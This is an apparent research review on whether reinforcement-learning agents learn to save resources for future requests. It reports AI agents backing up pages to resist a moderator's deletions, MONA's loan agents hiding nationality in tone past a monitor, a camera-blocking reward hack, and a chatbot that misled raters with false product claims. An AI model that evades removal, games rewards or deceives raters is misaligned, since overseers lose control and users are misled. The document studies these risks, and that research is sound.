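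Deleting leftovers is harder when the developer does not own the storage. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes a public site that self-identified AI agents reportedly used as a bulletin board for about two months. About half of the agents had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages, the agents made backups. At one point, the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

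After the July incident, OpenAI said it was introducing more isolated sandboxes, adding barriers between research systems and the internet, and continuously testing those barriers with simulated attacks. Krueger and colleagues' proposal to swap learners between environments separates a learner from what it left behind, whereas isolation aims to keep those leftovers out of reach of every other run. If isolation works, agents gain nothing by searching for leftovers, and training should gradually discourage searching wherever it lowers their reward. OpenAI is also building training environments that reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken and for distrusting unauthorised instructions. Because this changes the reward for the behaviour itself, it could also help where engineers have overlooked some shared storage.

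## Selection among learners and learned value estimates

The calculation for single requests covered one model, updated by policy-gradient training with each request's own reward. Developers also compare models and keep the better ones, and some algorithms learn to estimate what each action is worth. Krueger and colleagues found that either method can produce an agent that gives up reward now to be better off later, without any change to the rewards or the discount rate.

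### A game against one's past self

Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the other player is the agent itself at the previous step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +1/2 | 0 |

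In each row, defecting earns half a point more. But an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. In the running example's terms, c is 0.5 and b is 1. The agent cannot observe its last move, and its policy has a single weight, which sets the probability of defecting. The discount rate is 0. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more than it defects, because the incentive to cooperate is then no longer hidden.

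Their baseline was REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. These learners almost never ended up cooperating, as the per-request gradient predicts.

### Copying the best learners over the worst

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). The method trains many learners in parallel with different hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the gradient does not adjust. It periodically ranks the learners by recent performance and replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each learner in the bottom 20% with those of a randomly chosen learner from the top 20%. It then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes. A slower selection process like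 this, which runs on top of the gradient updates, is called an outer loop.

In the game, each learner still used REINFORCE with a discount rate of 0. The outer loop scored each learner by its reward at the last step before each round of copying. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and varied T, the number of steps between rounds.

Many of these populations learned to cooperate, especially when they were large and the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that cooperate unusually often, whose weights the outer loop can spread. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to do so.

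A second test gave similar results without any rewards. A model had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training almost never led to guesses above 0.5, but population-based training often did.

### A longer horizon

Krueger and colleagues propose two reasons why selection favours cooperation. One is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the gradient. If the outer loop scores a learner after ten steps, the learner's earlier choices will have affected its situation by then.

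To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase total reward over T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

An agent that saves on every request over a horizon of T requests gives up c each time but receives b only T − 1 times, because the last benefit arrives after the period the outer loop measures. Saving therefore raises the total when (T − 1)/T is greater than c/b. Two requests are enough in the running example, where the agent gives up 0.2 and gets back 0.3. In Krueger and colleagues' game, cooperation breaks even over two steps and comes out ahead over three. With T = 1, saving never raises the total.

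Yet population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even at T = 1, when its score covered only one step. A longer horizon cannot explain this. The other proposed explanation is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, because its weights have hardly changed, so it tends to start from a better position.

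Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate, each scoring 0. One switches to defecting and scores +1/2, because it cooperated the step before. The outer loop then replaces a second learner with a copy of the defector. The copy also scores +1/2 on its first defection, while the original defector falls to −1/2. If one continues the example, both defectors score −1/2 on the third step, less than the three remaining cooperators. The outer loop then replaces the defectors one by one, and within a few steps all five learners cooperate again.

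### When averages make saving look better

Correlation can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each action is worth. At a discount rate of 0, Krueger and colleagues' version averages the rewards the agent has received when taking each action. Their agent took the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

In the running example, the reward is 1 − c·a_t + b·a_{t−1}, so the two averages are

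Q(save) = 1 − c + b · P(saved last time | saves now)

Q(not save) = 1 + b · P(saved last time | does not save now)

Let Δ be the first probability minus the second. The difference between the averages is then bΔ − c, and saving looks better whenever

Δ > c/b

Over a long record, Δ is the correlation between one choice and the next. The threshold is 1/3 in the running example and 1/2 in Krueger and colleagues' game.

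If the agent saves with the same probability on every request, independently of what it did before, Δ is 0 and saving looks worse by c. But suppose the agent saved 95% of the time in one half of the record and 5% of the time in the other. Over the whole record, it had saved on the previous request in 90.5% of the cases where it saved and 9.5% of the cases where it did not. Δ is therefore 0.81, and saving looks better by 0.14, even though it looks worse by 0.1 within each half. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

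Policy-gradient training avoids the problem because it compares actions drawn from the same policy. Some policy-gradient methods train a second network to predict the return, but if its prediction does not depend on the agent's action, it serves only as a baseline. The paradox can arise when an estimate depends on the action and combines data from different policies.

Across 30 Q-learning runs, Krueger and colleagues found only 10 agents that mostly cooperated. Their main results make cooperation look more common, because they show five runs in which three agents went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and receiving −1/2, and began the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this help, every agent learned to defect. Once cooperation took hold, though, it could last through runs of 50,000 steps,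 compared with 3,000 in the original experiment.

In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed close to −0.07. An agent that cooperates with frequency p earns (p − 1)/2 on average, so an average of −0.07 corresponds to cooperating 86% of the time, in line with the observed range. The balance between cooperating and defecting probably corrects itself. During a long stretch of cooperation, an occasional defection looks good because it nearly always follows a cooperative step. When the agent switches to defecting, it gets +1/2 once and then −1/2 on each further defection, so defecting soon looks worse again.

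### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, a competitor, so cooperating lowers a learner's standing in the population. Swapping also weakens the correlation between a learner's action and the state it inherits, because another learner's move produced that state.

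It reduced cooperation to near the baseline in most of the tests, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The exception was population-based training with small populations and short intervals, where ten learners with T = 1 still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Chance may be part of the reason, because if the outer loop overwrites two of ten learners after every step, the whole population can soon descend from a single learner that happens to cooperate.

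Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The model predicted which article each user would click, and the articles it promoted changed both the users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training, with 20 learners and a round of copying every ten steps, made predictions more accurate but also changed the users faster. The outer loop copied weights without altering any hyperparameters, so selection alone produced the effect. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive.

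Swapping the recommenders did not noticeably reduce the change in users, and it made learning harder when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the environment grow different over time, so the best predictions in one may be wrong in another. Agents that work in different customers' accounts would probably have the same problem.

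### Outer loops in language-model training

Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. If agents could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last, this process would somewhat favor those that did. But he thinks such processes may exert "a much weaker degree of selection pressure" than gradient descent, depending on the details. He thinks looser selection, such as researchers trying several algorithms and keeping the ones that work, is weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely scheming is.

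Population-based training is the most direct test of this view, but Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) say in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that it "has seen little use in LLM post-training", the stage after pretraining. They trained eight learners at a time and compared them on separate validation tasks. A learner that fell far enough behind received the weights of a stronger one, usually from the top 30%.

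Their results show that an outer loop can raise scores substantially. With deliberately poor hyperparameters, eight independent learners averaged 41% on a logic-puzzle test near the end of training. Copying the better learners over the worse ones, without changing the hyperparameters, raised this to 70%, and changing the hyperparameters as well raised it to 76%. With well-tuned hyperparameters, independent learners already reached 75%, and the full method added only about two points.

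The learners in this experiment differed widely in score, so selection had large differences to act on. Saving would produce such differences only if each learner's score depended on what that learner had left behind. Xu and colleagues' setup makes this unlikely. In their personal-assistant benchmark, for example, the training and validation tasks use different simulated users, each with their own emails, calendars and files. An agent that left something useful in one user's files would gain nothing when it started work for another.

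A more common outer loop is choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, evaluating the model on 100 held-out runs every 100 steps, and keeping the best-scoring checkpoint for each reward design. This selects among only ten candidates, using noisy scores. At a success rate of about 90%, the standard error for 100 runs is three percentage points. In the running example, saving on 20% of requests instead of 10% raises the agent's average reward by only 0.02, even if the account persists throughout the evaluation. If success rates differed by a similar amount, chance would often hide the difference.

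Hyperparameter search usually passes on settings rather than learned behavior, so it has less direct influence over whether an agent saves, but it can change what the gradient rewards. In maze experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues, population-based training gradually increased the number of steps each update covered, which helped the agent learn to remember where a goal was. If developers let a search choose how many requests share one return, and scored the results on long series of requests, it might choose a longer return for a similar reason, and the gradient would then reward saving.

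### Training the next model on successful runs

Developers also generate many runs, keep the ones that succeed, and train the next model on them. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes a common method of this kind and warns that it can reinforce lucky guesses. A run can also be lucky because it inherits a full account, and whether training on such runs favours saving depends on where the runs come from.

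Suppose a request normally has a 50% chance of success. Saving a unit lowers this by 10 percentage points, and inheriting one raises it by 30. If all the runs come from one agent that saves half the time, the runs where it saves succeed 55% of the time, and the other runs succeed 65% of the time. The runs where it saves then make up only 46% of the successful runs, so the next model learns to save less.

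Now suppose the runs come equally from two agents with separate accounts, one of which saves 90% of the time and the other 10%. Most of the runs that include saving come from the first agent, which usually has plenty in its account. Runs that include saving succeed 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the rest, so 54% of the successful runs include saving. The next model therefore learns to save more, although saving made each agent less likely to succeed at its current request.

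*Don't lie to your friends* deals with lucky guesses by first looking for action sequences that reliably lead to good results. This would help if the luck were unrelated to the actions, but here the agent that saves also inherits more. Developers could avoid the error by comparing only runs that began with the same supplies. The effect may also be short-lived, because if the next model has one uniform habit and generates all of the following round's runs, the correlation between saving and inheriting more disappears and filtering discourages saving again.

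### Where weak selection could still matter

Carlsmith's comparison of selection with gradient descent matters most when the two push in opposite directions. If saving does not lower reward on the current request, the average gradient on saving is zero, and even weak selection could gradually make it more common. An outer loop that favoured well-supplied agents could therefore spread a habit such as leaving package folders behind much more easily than a habit of doing worse work to save credit.

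Researchers can also change the reward, which influences an agent much more than choosing among finished models does. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that can use tools while the user is still speaking. Reinforcement learning that did not reward this anticipation made it much rarer. On one measure, the share of cases in which the agent used a tool before the user had finished fell from 100% to 21%. The developers then added a reward for anticipation and released the model trained with it. Developers who noticed that their agents never saved for later could also add a reward for saving, and gradient updates would then produce most of the change in behavior. I think this feedback loop matters even if Carlsmith is right about blind selection.

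A model that understands how developers choose between models could also adapt to selection without many rounds of copying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training might produce "influence-seekers", models that want developers to select and deploy them and will give up current reward for this. Such a model might save resources if it expected developers to choose whichever agent did best over a month of requests. *Fitness-Seekers* shows that this motive would do well under selection for deployment, but not that training is likely to create it.

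### No repetition with language models so far

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to train a language model on Krueger and colleagues' game. The closest work studies how models respond to prompts. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tells a model that its partner is a "continuation" or "fork" of itself, with the same conversation up to that point, and varies the payoffs to measure what the model will give up for the partner. This could show whether a model already favours its own successors, but not whether training on one request at a time would teach it to.

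*Coopshift* (2026) tested models at different stages of training in seven games. It gave them the same record of past rounds and told them either that the current round was the last, or that there was a 99% chance of another and they should maximise their long-run points. These instructions made cooperation more or less common depending on the game and the model. A language model's cooperation in one game is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat its own future requests.

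Researchers could test this directly by training a language model on a series of requests that share an account, where they know how much saving lowers the reward for the current request and raises it for later ones. They could compare ordinary policy-gradient training with population-based training, then repeat both while swapping the accounts between learners. If saving became more common under the policy gradient alone, despite the lower immediate reward, the one-weight calculation would be missing something important about language models.

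## Graders that reward being ready for later work

In the running example, a saved unit is worth 0.3 to the next request, but that reward comes too late to affect the update for the request that saved it. A grader can get around this by immediately rewarding what the agent leaves behind. For example, a reviewer might give the coding agent extra marks for a tidy repository, a reusable script, clear notes or $18 of unspent credit. The agent gets these marks in the same episode as the saving, so ordinary per-request training reinforces the saving even if no later request arrives.

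### How much foresight is enough

Suppose the grader adds a fraction f of the benefit it predicts for the next request. The reward becomes

R_t = 1 − c·a_t + b·a_{t−1} + f·b·a_t

and the expected gradient becomes (f·b − c)·p(1 − p). Saving pays when f·b is greater than c, which with c = 0.1 and b = 0.3 means when f is above 1/3. At p = 0.5, a grader who credits half the benefit gives a gradient of +0.0125. One who credits all of it gives +0.05, exactly the gradient of the long-run average reward. An accurate grader can therefore supply everything that per-request training leaves out.

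Training depends on the grader's prediction, even when it is wrong. If engineers empty the account every night and the grader's prediction doesn't reflect this, the agent still learns to save. If a saved unit is worth only 0.05 to the next request but the grader predicts 0.3 and credits it in full, saving raises the agent's reward by 0.2 but lowers the combined result of the two requests by 0.05. If the grader is a set of software tests that don't check the account, f is zero.

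### Short-term reward for long-term profit

Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants a model to work for the company's long-term profit, so it immediately rewards actions that seem likely to increase that profit. He says the model may learn to aim for the reward itself. But if the overseers judge well enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that really pursues long-term profit.

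In the second case, Carlsmith thinks it's natural to say that training directly pushes the model towards the longer-term goal. He still doesn't count the later profit as part of the incentivized episode, because the updates depend on predicted rather than actual profit. He notes that a perfect predictor could lead to the same updates as waiting to see what happened.

A coding agent that saves money to get a good grade and one that saves to help tomorrow's request go well might both leave $18 in the account. Researchers could tell them apart by keeping the account open but telling the agent that today's grader will ignore the balance. The agent that saves for the grade should then stop, while the other should continue. However, an agent that saves out of habit would also continue.

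### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of crediting an action with all the later rewards in its episode, MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, r^I, plus an approval reward, r^A, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

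π(s) = argmax ( r^I(s, π(s)) + r^A(s, π(s)) )

Training on one request at a time is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses early steps to set up a high score that its developers would not want. If rewards from later steps are never used to train earlier steps, training gives the agent no reason to prepare such a scheme, even if the overseer wouldn't recognise it.

In one experiment, a language model had to summarise a simulated loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average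 at most 0.4.

The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and five random seeds for each. The ordinary agents scored above 0.4. They had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in more sceptical language, and then to base decisions on the tone of their own summaries. The MONA agents scored about 0.4. Both kinds almost entirely avoided the penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents did much worse and the MONA agents did about the same.

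The hidden hint is much like a saved unit, since the agent leaves it for itself to use later. Agents left the hint when the summary received credit for the later decision, but not when that credit was cut off, which fits the calculation for single requests. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether approval can teach foresight, because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were qualitatively the same.

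A simpler experiment, in a small grid world, is better evidence on that point. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. Without approval, an agent that considered only the next reward failed, because walking to the box loses points now and earns them only later. It succeeded when given approval computed from a policy that did the task properly. The agent could also hack the task by blocking a camera and then scoring with two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original project's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hack 91.5% of the time, whereas MONA never did and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

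Heath replaced that overseer, which had perfect foresight, with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It may have needed more training, since this run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

### Saving as far as the overseer approves

Farquhar and colleagues prove that short-sighted training produces the best long-term policy if the approval for an action equals the true value of the situation it leads to, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. In the running example, a grader that gives this approval has f = 1.

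The overseer doesn't have to be a good saver. Suppose the approval comes from an expert who never saves but correctly judges that starting a request with a spare unit is worth 0.3. Saving then earns 0.3 in approval and loses 0.1 in immediate reward, so the agent learns to save.

What the agent learns to leave behind therefore depends on what the overseer thinks is valuable and proper. An overseer might approve of leaving a package folder, give nothing for unspent credit, and deduct marks for leaving open a cloud account that the agent was told to close. Training would then encourage leaving the folder, discourage saving credit wherever that lowers the immediate reward, and more strongly discourage leaving the account open. The overseer gives no marks for a form of saving it has not thought about, however useful that saving would be later.

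### A bonus for being able to do future tasks

Before MONA, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed a formula that could take the place of a grader's judgement. They wanted to stop agents from causing needless damage. A robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but developers can't list everything it shouldn't break. Krakovna and colleagues reasoned that a broken vase matters because someone may later want a task done that needs the vase. So they add a bonus for still being able to do possible future tasks. At the end of the current task, it is

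β · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N_i]

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, N_i is the number of steps the best policy would need to finish it from the current state, and β sets how much future tasks count. With γ = 0.99, a task ten steps away contributes 0.90 before weighting, and an impossible task contributes nothing. The agent only simulates these tasks, so it can learn from the bonus without receiving a second task.

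The bonus is close to Turner and colleagues' measure of power, so an agent trained on it should learn to keep its options open. Krakovna and colleagues call the resulting problem interference. If a person is about to eat some food, eating it will make every future task that involves the food impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If nothing in the environment is random, the credit is the smaller of the two agents' values for the task, and they prove that the real agent no longer has a reason to interfere.

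They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a sushi dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a customer. An agent with the plain bonus took the dish off the belt in every episode, while one with the comparison left it alone. When a neural network estimated the bonus, adding the comparison reduced interference from an average of 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. In three other grid worlds, agents without a bonus caused one or two side effects per episode. Agents with the exactly computed bonus caused none, with or without the comparison.

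If the coding agent did nothing, its account would still hold $20. Spending most of that on a large machine lowers the bonus because it rules out some future tasks. Obtaining another $10 does not raise the bonus, because the imaginary agent used for comparison would have only $20. Taking shared credit that another program is about to use does not raise it either. The plain bonus would reward both. However, the comparison also removes any reward for writing a new reusable script, since doing nothing would not have produced one, so it encourages the agent to preserve resources but not to prepare new ones.

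Developers could choose a more active default, such as the behaviour of a careful programmer who leaves scripts behind. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose the default. Nobody can compute the best policy for every future task on a real computer system, so a human or a language model would have to estimate the bonus, which would again depend on the grader's judgement.

### What graders of coding agents reward

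Some recent research systems score efficiency or reusability. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a reward model that scores software agents against a separate rubric for each reported problem. The criteria can include staying within a reasonable number of steps and not repeating checks that don't help. This encourages efficiency within a request, but the grader doesn't reward leaving anything for the next one.

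*CODESKILL* (2026) comes closer to rewarding preparation. It uses reinforcement learning to improve how a bank of reusable skills for coding agents is written and maintained. One part of the reward is the share of yes-or-no questions that a judge answers favorably. Another part is how much better a frozen coding model does with a skill than its average over four attempts without it.

The rubric-writing instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), by contrast, forbid separate criteria for clean-up, or for moving repeated code into shared helper functions, unless the visible changes show a concrete risk "that affects the task outcome". A grader following them would give almost no credit for tidying that helps only later requests. Such a rule is reasonable because a model that judges tidiness may reward harmless differences in style.

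### Looking prepared

An agent rewarded for seeming ready may learn to seem ready without being ready. Suppose a grader with f = 0.5 gives 0.15 for a reusable script, and writing a good one lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, for a net gain of 0.05. If a confident description of a script that doesn't work lowers the reward by only 0.01 and gets the same credit, its net gain is 0.14. Training then favours the fake unless the grader catches more than 60% of fakes, assuming the only penalty for a caught fake is losing the credit.

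Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found this pattern in shopping advice. They trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of a conversation, when the rater still had to guess how the purchase would turn out, and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. The raters in training were language models, but 200 people then tested the two chatbots, rating the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

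| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart. The first chatbot had learned to make people expect too much, for example by claiming that a television had a feature it lacked.

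A detailed rubric does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. Even with a strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and answers grew longer, with more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. But the criterion "leaves notes for the next developer" also rewards including something, and an agent could satisfy it with pages of notes that nobody needs.

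The grader could be allowed to see what happens next, as in Liang and colleagues' work, for example by trying a sample request with the leftover resources. Farquhar and colleagues warn against this. In a variant of the loan experiment, they based approval on the decision that a frozen model made from each summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Similarly, grading by a trial request could reward the coding agent for leaving a hidden password that a human grader would not approve.

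Which risk is greater depends on what the agent leaves. A grader can check an account balance directly, so prediction should work fairly well for unspent credit. The value of a script or notes is much harder to judge without using them. For those, a trial request seems worth the risk if the grader also inspects everything the agent left and can withhold reward for anything the agent should not have kept.

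## Training on a sequence of tasks

A grader who rewards preparation has to predict what later requests will need. Developers can avoid the need for this prediction by putting several requests in one training episode. Rewards from later requests then count toward the return for earlier actions, so training directly rewards saving resources to the extent that it helps.

Suppose an episode in the running example holds two requests, and the agent starts with nothing. Saving on the first request now brings a net gain of 0.2. Saving on the second loses 0.1, because the episode ends before the agent can use the saved unit. An agent that can tell the requests apart will learn to save on the first and not on the second.

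An agent that can't tell its position in the chain has to save equally often on both requests. If the return for each action is the sum of the present reward and all later rewards in the chain, the credit for saving is +0.2 on the first request and −0.1 on the last, for a total of +0.1. A third request raises the total to +0.3, because each extra request adds b − c = 0.2 while the loss on the last request stays the same. The expected gradient is the total credit multiplied by p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, it is +0.075 for a chain of three, whereas scoring the same three requests separately gives −0.075.

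### Learning across attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on several linked attempts or tasks, so that early ones get credit for helping later ones. An influential early version, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to slowly adjust the weights of a recurrent neural network. The network carries an internal state from one step to the next and keeps it between attempts in the same environment, so it can use information from one attempt in the next.

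According to the documentation of garage, a software library for reinforcement learning, the original implementation joins all the attempts into one long episode and computes returns across it. A move that earns no reward but reveals where the goal is can therefore get credit for a quick success in the next attempt. The network saves information in its internal state, while recent versions for language models save it as text or code.

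### Several attempts at one task

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting point, and the sequence ends as soon as one succeeds. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on it and a plan for the next one. By default, it can read its reflections and the records of its earlier attempts.

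The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

G = g_t⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ·g⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ²·g⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

where g_t⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from the rest of the present attempt and g⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the return from the whole of the next one. The discount between attempts, γ, was normally 0.6. Training also scores each reflection by the reward of the attempt that follows it.

The strongest baseline used the same model and underlying algorithm as LaMer, but trained on independent attempts. It made 24 attempts at each task per update, while LaMer made eight sequences of up to three attempts. The table shows success rates.

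| Environment | Training | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Independent attempts | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | Independent attempts | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | LaMer | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Independent attempts | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% |

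On Minesweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent did worse than the baseline on its first attempt and much better overall. An agent that gives up some immediate reward to learn things it can use later would be expected to show this pattern. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the LaMer agent's return on Minesweeper, measured from the start of a sequence, is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. But the weaker first attempts may have another cause, since the LaMer agent had only a third as many first attempts to practise on.

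An agent's later success also depends on the quality of what it leaves itself. Agents that could read only their reflections solved 80.5% of Minesweeper games within three attempts, compared with 74.4% for agents that could read both their reflections and the raw records, and 69.5% for agents that could read only the raw records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone give more focused guidance.

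LaMer rewards an agent for actions that help it retry a problem it has just failed. It doesn't reward saving anything for a different request, and once the agent succeeds, it has no later attempt to prepare for.

### Skills that pass from one task to the next

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained an agent on pairs of similar tasks. The agent writes code to use simulated everyday apps. It can define a function, such as one that logs in to a music service, and call it straight away. If the function runs without errors, the agent saves it in a library that it can use during the second task.

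The returns for the two tasks are

R₁ = r₁ + (1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a skill from the first)

R₂ = r₂ + (1 if the second task succeeds and uses a skill from the first)

where r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary rewards, between 0 and 1. The first return doesn't include r₂ itself. Instead, it includes a fixed bonus as large as the reward for completing a whole task. Unlike a grader's prediction, this bonus depends on what actually happens in the second task. But it rewards the use of a skill whether or not the skill helped, so a function that saves no work can earn as much as one that makes the difference between success and failure.

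Wang and colleagues ran their test on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks come in groups of three with similar instructions. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,129 successful examples from a stronger model. They compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning on single tasks, with and without the same examples.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Groups with all three completed | Average steps |
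|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks, no examples | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 |
| Single tasks, after examples | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 |
| Pairs of tasks, with library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Pairs of tasks, library emptied for the test | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |

Emptying the library hardly changed the share of single tasks the agent completed, but it made the agent slower and less likely to complete all three tasks in a group. The agent trained on pairs also generated 59% fewer tokens than the one trained on single tasks without examples. That reduction probably came from the examples, because the single-task agent that had seen them generated even fewer tokens.

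Another comparison is more relevant to whether agents learn to save. Wang and colleagues kept the pairs and the shared library but gave each task only its own reward, which is per-request training in a persistent environment. This agent completed 55.4% of groups, compared with 60.7% for an agent that received bonuses for creating and using skills. The agent trained without bonuses also built a smaller library and used fewer of its skills.

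The agent still saved skills, though its return included no reward for helping with the second task. The examples had already taught it to save them. It also carried out the current task by writing a function, so saving may have lowered its reward very little, or even raised it. The comparison is limited because the bonuses rewarded using skills as well as creating them, and the reported averages come from repeated tests of one trained model per method.

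### When including later rewards isn't enough

Wang and colleagues also tried giving both tasks a bonus whenever both succeeded, whether or not the agent used a skill. This resembles a summed return, since the first task gets credit for success in the second. Yet this agent used skills even less than an agent trained with only each task's own reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training the agent often completed both tasks without using saved skills, so the bonus reinforced not using them.

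Another reason may be that saved skills barely increased the next task's reward. After fine-tuning on the examples, the model completed 55.2% of tasks with the library and 54.8% without it, so this benefit, b in the running example, was close to zero when reinforcement learning began. The library did reduce the number of steps, but the reward didn't count steps. Including the second task's success in the return therefore added almost no reward for creating a skill.

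The running example treats b as fixed, but for notes and skills it depends on how well the agent can use them. It can even start out negative, as it did when the library lowered the model's completion rate from 34.7% to 30.7% before any training. Later rewards therefore can't give the agent much reason to save until training has made it better at using what it saved. The bonus for using skills may have helped, since it rewarded the agent for practising.

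Unlike in the running example, longer chains didn't strengthen the habit here. The share of completed groups was 54.8% with three tasks per chain and 60.7% with two. Wang and colleagues think that the first of three similar tasks produces most of the useful skills, and that differences between the agents' libraries make later attempts harder to compare. Their bonus for creating a skill also doesn't grow with the number of later tasks that use it.

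An agent can get better results with a library of skills without having learned to save for later tasks. In *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent with such a library completed 89.9% of simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But a separate teacher model wrote the skills, and the agent's reward depended only on its present task, so it learned to use the library without being rewarded for adding to it.

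### Connect the Dots

*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of an agent that handles one request after another. Its agent solves a sequence of different tasks in the same environment. Between tasks, it updates a "hint", which is text that the training system adds to the agent's instructions for the next task.

For an action while solving task j in a sequence of S tasks, the return is the average reward from that task to the end:

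R_j = (r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S) / (S − j + 1)

The return for writing a hint also averages the rewards of all the tasks that follow, together with a small reward for using the right format. The method calculates advantages by comparing each return with the average return at the same position across eight parallel sequences.

In Frozenlake-Obscure, one of the test environments, the agent has to cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. It has four moves, but it doesn't know which one goes up, down, left or right. The directions differ between environments but stay the same for all four tasks in a sequence, so a good hint records which move goes in which direction.

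Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these sequences. The agent's success rate rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task, for which it had no hint, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the two tasks therefore grew from 10 percentage points to 31, which is good evidence that the agent became better at carrying information forward.

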